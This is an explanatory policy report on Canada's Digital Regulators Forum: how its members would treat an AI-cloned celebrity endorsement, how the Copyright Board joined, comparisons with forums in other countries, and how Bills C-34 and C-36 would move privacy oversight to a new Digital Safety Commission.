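Suppose a Canadian company pays a social media platform to show a short video in which a well-known singer appears to praise the headphones it sells. The company made the video without the singer's knowledge, using AI to clone the singer's face and voice from concert footage and recordings.

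| Part of the advertisement | Law that may apply | What a forum member can do |
|---|---|---|
| The singer's supposed recommendation | Competition Act | The Bureau can ask the Tribunal or a court to stop it and impose a penalty |
| The use of the singer's face and voice | PIPEDA | The OPC can investigate and recommend that the company stop |
| The copying of recordings to make the clone | Copyright Act, if the copying needs permission | The Copyright Board can set royalties if a collective society licenses such uses |
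| Showing the video as a paid post | Probably none of the CRTC's statutes | The CRTC can do little |
| Sending the video by email or text | CASL | The CRTC can fine the company if recipients had not consented |

The Competition Bureau has the strongest case. The Competition Act prohibits false or misleading claims that could affect what people buy. It also bars a company from publishing a testimonial unless the person who gave it has already published it or approved it in writing. Healy argues in *CGI Social Media Influencers & Deceptive Marketing* that even invented, computer-generated influencers can mislead consumers. A clone of a real singer is more likely to mislead them, because fans may trust that singer's judgment.

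The OPC could rely on its reasoning about Grok. The clone appears to be about the singer, so it is personal information, and the singer would not expect concert footage to be used in an endorsement. The maker of the cloning tool might also be held responsible. The Grok case concerned only sexualized images, but Samra reads it as a warning that AI developers may be accountable for other harmful or foreseeable misuse.

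The Bureau and the OPC would therefore examine the same video for different reasons, and small changes to the facts would leave only one of them with a clear case. If the singer had agreed to the clone but the company lied about the battery life, the problem would be deceptive marketing, and the OPC would have no obvious role. If the company had no permission but prominently labelled the video as an AI imitation, buyers might not be misled, and the privacy complaint would be stronger.

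Copyright law gives the singer limited protection because it covers songs, recordings and performances, but not a face or the sound of a voice. If the company copied recordings to make the clone, the owner of those recordings, often a record label, could sue. The Copyright Board could not hear that lawsuit, but it could help with an honest version of the advertisement, for instance by licensing an old song whose owner nobody can find.

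The CRTC's powers depend almost entirely on how the advertisement reaches people. A paid post probably falls under the exclusion for material that users upload to social media. The same video on television would be the broadcaster's responsibility. If the company used the cloned voice in automated sales calls, the CRTC's telemarketing rules would apply.

Some of the harm falls outside all four remits. No member can order the platform to take the video down on its own authority, and the Competition Act protects a publisher that accepts an advertisement in good faith from an identified Canadian advertiser. No general federal rule requires a label on synthetic advertising, although the government consulted on the transparency of AI-created content until 23 September 2026 (Telecompaper, *Canadian government consults on increasing AI transparency*, 2026). The criminal law would not help either.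 Bill C-16, which the OPC was reviewing in February 2026, would make it a crime to distribute deepfakes without consent, but only certain sexual or nude ones.

None of the four regulators can make the company pay the singer what a real endorsement would have cost. The singer could seek damages in the Federal Court after the OPC had reported on a complaint, but suing under provincial law is more direct. Several provinces let people claim compensation when a business uses their name or likeness without permission to sell something.

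## How members are added: the Copyright Board and possible later members

Under the forum's Terms of Reference, members may invite "other relevant Canadian agencies" to join, or to attend meetings on an ad hoc basis, only if all existing members agree. The Competition Bureau's copy of the Terms describes no application process, so an agency that wanted to join would have to persuade the members to invite it.

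Ad hoc attendance lets the members work with an agency before they commit to admitting it. A guest would presumably have no say in decisions that need unanimity, such as the choice of chair.

The clause does not define "relevant". The forum's purpose is the best guide, but so many businesses now operate online that most economic regulators could claim some connection with digital markets. In practice, the existing members decide which agencies are relevant.

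Provincial agencies may also be eligible. The Terms describe the three founders as federal agencies but require only that new members be Canadian. The members could invite Quebec's privacy regulator, which enforces the province's own law on how businesses handle personal information. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this. Inviting an agency from one province would also raise the question of why agencies from the others were not invited.

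There is no procedure for leaving, but participation is voluntary, so a member could presumably withdraw by telling the others. Three members probably could not expel a fourth, because the Terms list the members by name and any amendment needs the consent of each of them. The Terms also have no rule for what happens if Parliament abolishes a member or gives its work to another agency.

### The Copyright Board's admission

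The members have used the clause once, to add the Copyright Board, which joined in August 2024, 14 months after the forum began. They announced the addition on 10 September. The heads of all four members commented in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Copyright Board of Canada joins Canadian Digital Regulators Forum* (2024).

Philippe Dufresne, then the chair, welcomed "an important area of expertise". Vicky Eatrides of the CRTC said that sharing approaches helped the regulators respond to technologies changing their sectors. Matthew Boswell of the Competition Bureau expected the Board's experience to be useful as the forum went further into AI policy, and hoped the members could act quickly and on good evidence.

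Drew Olsen, speaking for the Copyright Board, focused more on what the Board needed. It was completing a modernization and defining its role as a "marketplace facilitator and economic regulator", which Olsen said it could not do alone. The Board was a very small agency, so it probably had more to gain from shared research than any of the founders.

The founders' reasons for adding the Board would fit almost any agency with relevant expertise, and no founder mentioned a project that had suffered from the Board's absence. The timing suggests that AI was the main reason, because the forum was about to move from training its staff to analyzing AI policy, and copyright was an obvious gap.

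The Board's admission changed little in the Terms of Reference. A sentence after the list of founders now gives the month the Board joined, and Olsen's signature appears with those of the other three heads. The Terms suggest a review when the membership changes, but the current text does not show whether the members changed anything else.

No other agency had joined by July 2026, when the Terms still listed four members. The forum publishes no minutes, so it is harder to tell whether any other agency has attended a meeting as a guest. Policy Horizons Canada took part in the public workshop in May 2026, but that was not a meeting of the members.

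### Should the forum plan its membership?

Dana Cramer, then a doctoral candidate at Toronto Metropolitan University and York University, criticized this gradual approach in 2025. Cramer argues that a forum should start from the business models of online platforms and work out which regulators it needs. A music streaming service, for instance, competes for subscribers, collects data on what they listen to, distributes content and pays for the rights to it.

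The Canadian forum has done fairly well by this test. Cramer writes that platforms' business models span competition, content, privacy and intellectual property, and the forum's four present members cover roughly these subjects. The criticism therefore applies more to the forum's first 14 months, when it had no copyright member, than to its current membership.

Cramer also warns that a new member can slow a forum down, because the other members have to spend time integrating it. There is little evidence of this in Canada. The synthetic media paper came out 13 months after the Copyright Board joined, with a contribution from the Board. Three members might have published it sooner, but without the part on authorship and payment. Members can also work in smaller groups, as the OPC and the Competition Bureau did on digital design.

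Cramer is also concerned that no memorandum of understanding covers all four members. Cramer believes that relying on the Terms of Reference instead leaves the forum without the "teeth" it would need for coordinated regulation.

A new memorandum would probably achieve less than Cramer hopes. It could settle whom to contact, when to notify another agency and how to handle documents, but it could not authorize an agency to disclose information that a statute requires it to protect. The memorandum on CASL, the anti-spam law, works only because CASL already permits the agencies to share information.

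The Copyright Board also has less use for confidential evidence than the other members, since it sets royalties and does not investigate companies. If the Competition Bureau gave it evidence about a streaming service in a tariff case, the service could reasonably object that it had no chance to respond. A memorandum among all four members would need to keep such material away from the people deciding the case.

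### Forums in other countries

The Canadian forum is the only one of the five national forums with a copyright body. The others have mostly added financial or online safety regulators to the core of competition, privacy and communications regulators.

| Country | Forum began | Subjects its members regulate |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | July 2020 | Competition, data protection, communications and online safety; financial services since April 2021 |
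| Netherlands | 2021 | Competition, data protection, media, financial markets |
| Ireland | 2022 | Competition, data protection, communications, media and online safety |
| Australia | 2022 | Competition, privacy, communications and media, online safety |
| Canada | June 2023 | Competition, privacy, broadcasting and telecommunications; copyright since August 2024 |

The British forum, the DRCF, also began without all its members. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority joined nine months after the forum's launch. The Dutch forum included a financial regulator from the start. It is hard to say which approach worked better, because none of the five forums Cramer compared had yet produced any joint regulation at the time.

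Canada could not exactly copy the British forum's addition of the Financial Conduct Authority, which oversees how financial firms treat their customers. The Superintendent of Financial Institutions, whom von Finckenstein and Denham wanted to include in 2022, mainly checks that banks and insurers remain sound. The Financial Consumer Agency of Canada and the provincial securities commissions are closer equivalents. If the forum wanted to work on investment apps, whether provincial agencies can join would become a practical question.

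Online safety is the more pressing gap in the forum's membership. Canada does not yet have an online safety regulator, but the government has proposed one that would also take over much of the OPC's work. The UK gave online safety to Ofcom, which was already a member of the UK forum, the DRCF, so that forum did not need a new member. Australia has a separate eSafety Commissioner, who sits on its forum alongside the privacy regulator.

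### What Bills C-34 and C-36 would change

The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission to oversee large social media platforms and major AI chatbots. Platforms would have to ban accounts for people under 16 until the regulator approved their plans for protecting children, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

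Bill C-36 followed on 15 June. It would rename the new body the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada and put it in charge of private-sector privacy. A new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act would replace the privacy rules in PIPEDA, the current law for businesses.

| Subject | Responsible now | Responsible under the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses' handling of personal information | OPC | Proposed Commission |
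| Federal institutions' handling of personal information | OPC | OPC |
| Privacy provisions connected with CASL | OPC | Proposed Commission |
| Safety on social media and AI chatbots | No dedicated federal regulator | Proposed Commission |

Cabinet would appoint the proposed Commission's five full-time members and designate one of them, other than the chairperson, as Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), this person would take over many of the Privacy Commissioner's current tasks, including investigating complaints and auditing companies.

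The main difference is what could happen after an investigation. The new Commissioner could issue a notice proposing an order or a penalty, and the company could ask the proposed Commission to review it. Under the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-36* (2026), the Commission could not delegate its decision on the review to the Commissioner. The company could then appeal certain decisions to the Federal Court. Penalties could reach $25 million or 5% of global revenue, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

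### The argument over moving privacy

In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the Government of Canada justifies the bill by saying that companies' voluntary efforts have not kept pace with online harms. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for C-36, has called the proposed Commission "a regulator with teeth". This is a reason to give a privacy regulator stronger powers, but not necessarily to choose a new one. The Justice Department's statement describes the new arrangement but doesn't explain why it would be better than a stronger OPC.

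Dufresne had wanted the stronger powers for the OPC itself, most recently in the Grok case. C-36 would create these powers but give them to another agency.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, has set out the objections in most detail. His main concern in *Canada's Digital Super-Regulator* is independence. The Privacy Commissioner is an Agent of Parliament, whose appointment both the House and the Senate approve. Cabinet would appoint the new Commissioner to a body where Geist expects most members to concentrate on online content.

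Under the bill, members would hold office during good behaviour, and Cabinet could remove them only for cause. That would make it difficult to dismiss a member over an unwelcome decision, but Parliament would still have a smaller role in choosing the privacy regulator than it has now.

Geist also doubts that five people can oversee both the largest platforms' content and how businesses across the economy handle personal information. Privacy law covers banks, airlines, insurers and shops, and much of their work is unrelated to social media. Geist also asks whether Canada will keep the European Union's recognition of its privacy protection as adequate for transfers of personal data, since the EU expects an independent regulator. He does not predict that Canada will lose this recognition.

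Age verification is a more concrete example. To enforce the ban on under-16s, platforms may need to check users' identity documents or scan their faces. C-34 would require the new regulator to consult the Privacy Commissioner when developing rules for these checks, but C-36 would repeal that requirement. By then, the proposed Commission would have its own privacy specialists.

David Loukidelis, British Columbia's privacy commissioner from 1999 to 2010, shares these concerns and considers the transfer unnecessarily risky, according to *David Loukidelis on Why Stripping Privacy Enforcement from Canada’s Privacy Commissioner*, an episode of Geist's Law Bytes podcast. Global News found that some experts praised the plan while others were concerned about it.

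Geist knows of no peer democracy that gives both jobs to one body. In the UK and Australia, separate regulators coordinate on subjects such as age checks, and the two Australian regulators signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2026. Combining the jobs in Canada would make that coordination internal, which might be quicker but would also be less visible. The privacy side could be overruled without anyone outside the body knowing there had been a disagreement.

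### Money and timing

The federal budget of 5 November 2026 provided C$176.3 million over five years to establish the proposed Commission. This averages about $35 million a year, more than seven times what the Copyright Board planned to spend in 2025–26. Cole (2026), in *Ottawa earmarks $176 million to establish online super regulator*, notes that the budget gave few details of the rollout, which the government had earlier expected to take up to 18 months.

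Neither bill is law yet. On 5 December, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of testimony left on C-34 and was due to begin considering amendments in the new year, MediaPolicy.ca reported. The government has a majority, so it can largely decide which amendments succeed.

C-36 has made less progress. In late July it was at second reading with no debate yet, according to Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026). It had still not passed when Cole reported on the budget in November. It also depends on C-34, because cabinet could not bring the new privacy law into force before the proposed Commission existed, and C-34 would create that Commission.

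The transfer may be years away. Parliament Audit reports that the new privacy law is not expected to take effect until about 2030. Until then, the OPC would continue to oversee businesses, so it could remain the forum's privacy member, with the same powers, even after the new online safety regulator opens.

### The proposed Commission and the forum

The Terms of Reference do not deal with a transfer like this, so its effect on the forum is open to interpretation. The Justice Department's statement and the clauses of C-36 on cooperation between regulators do not mention the forum, and neither document shows what officials intend.

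On the most natural reading of the Terms, the proposed Commission would not inherit the OPC's seat. The Terms name the OPC as a member, not whichever agency oversees private-sector privacy, and C-36 would not abolish the OPC. To join, the Commission would need an invitation from all four members. The OPC could therefore block the agency that had taken over much of its work from joining, although there is no sign that it would want to.

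The OPC would have less to contribute on digital markets once it no longer oversaw businesses. It would still know about AI in federal institutions, many of which buy their systems from technology companies, and it would bring an independent view of privacy. No rule requires a member to remain "relevant" after joining. The OPC could stay, withdraw or agree to new Terms that gave its place to the proposed Commission.

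C-36 would also let the proposed Commission make agreements with two of the members, the CRTC and the Commissioner of Competition, to coordinate their activities, handle complaints of mutual interest, publish research and share information. The bill names neither the Copyright Board nor the OPC, but Cabinet could add other bodies by regulation.

These agreements would go further than the forum can. In the case of the headphone advertisement with a cloned singer, the proposed Commission could give the Competition Bureau evidence about how the company obtained the singer's recordings, and the Bureau could share what it knew in return. C-36 would do much to close the gap in joint investigations that Dufresne had complained about, but only for the body that replaces the OPC.

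The bill also shows why a memorandum would not be enough. It would amend the Competition Act, the Broadcasting Act, the Telecommunications Act and the statute that established the CRTC to let the Competition Bureau and the CRTC share information in this way. Each agreement would have to keep the information confidential and limit its use to the original purpose. The Bureau could not pass on evidence from the proposed Commission to the Copyright Board at a forum meeting without express consent.

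The proposed Commission could thus work on cases with two of the forum's founders without joining. The main reasons to invite it would be shared research, agreed priorities and contact with the Copyright Board. The members could first invite it to attend meetings ad hoc while it hired staff and wrote its rules. They have already agreed in the Terms to work together, where appropriate, as laws on the digital economy change.

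If it did join, the chairperson would be the obvious choice to represent it, but the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner would know more about the work that had come from the OPC. The Copyright Board chose Olsen over its Chair, which suggests that the members are flexible about who represents them.

The members would probably have to revise the Terms even if they invited no new members. C-36 would replace the OPC with the proposed Commission in CASL's rules on consultation and information sharing, and the Privacy Commissioner would no longer have a role in enforcing CASL. The Terms, however, leave CASL cases to a memorandum that names the Privacy Commissioner as a party.
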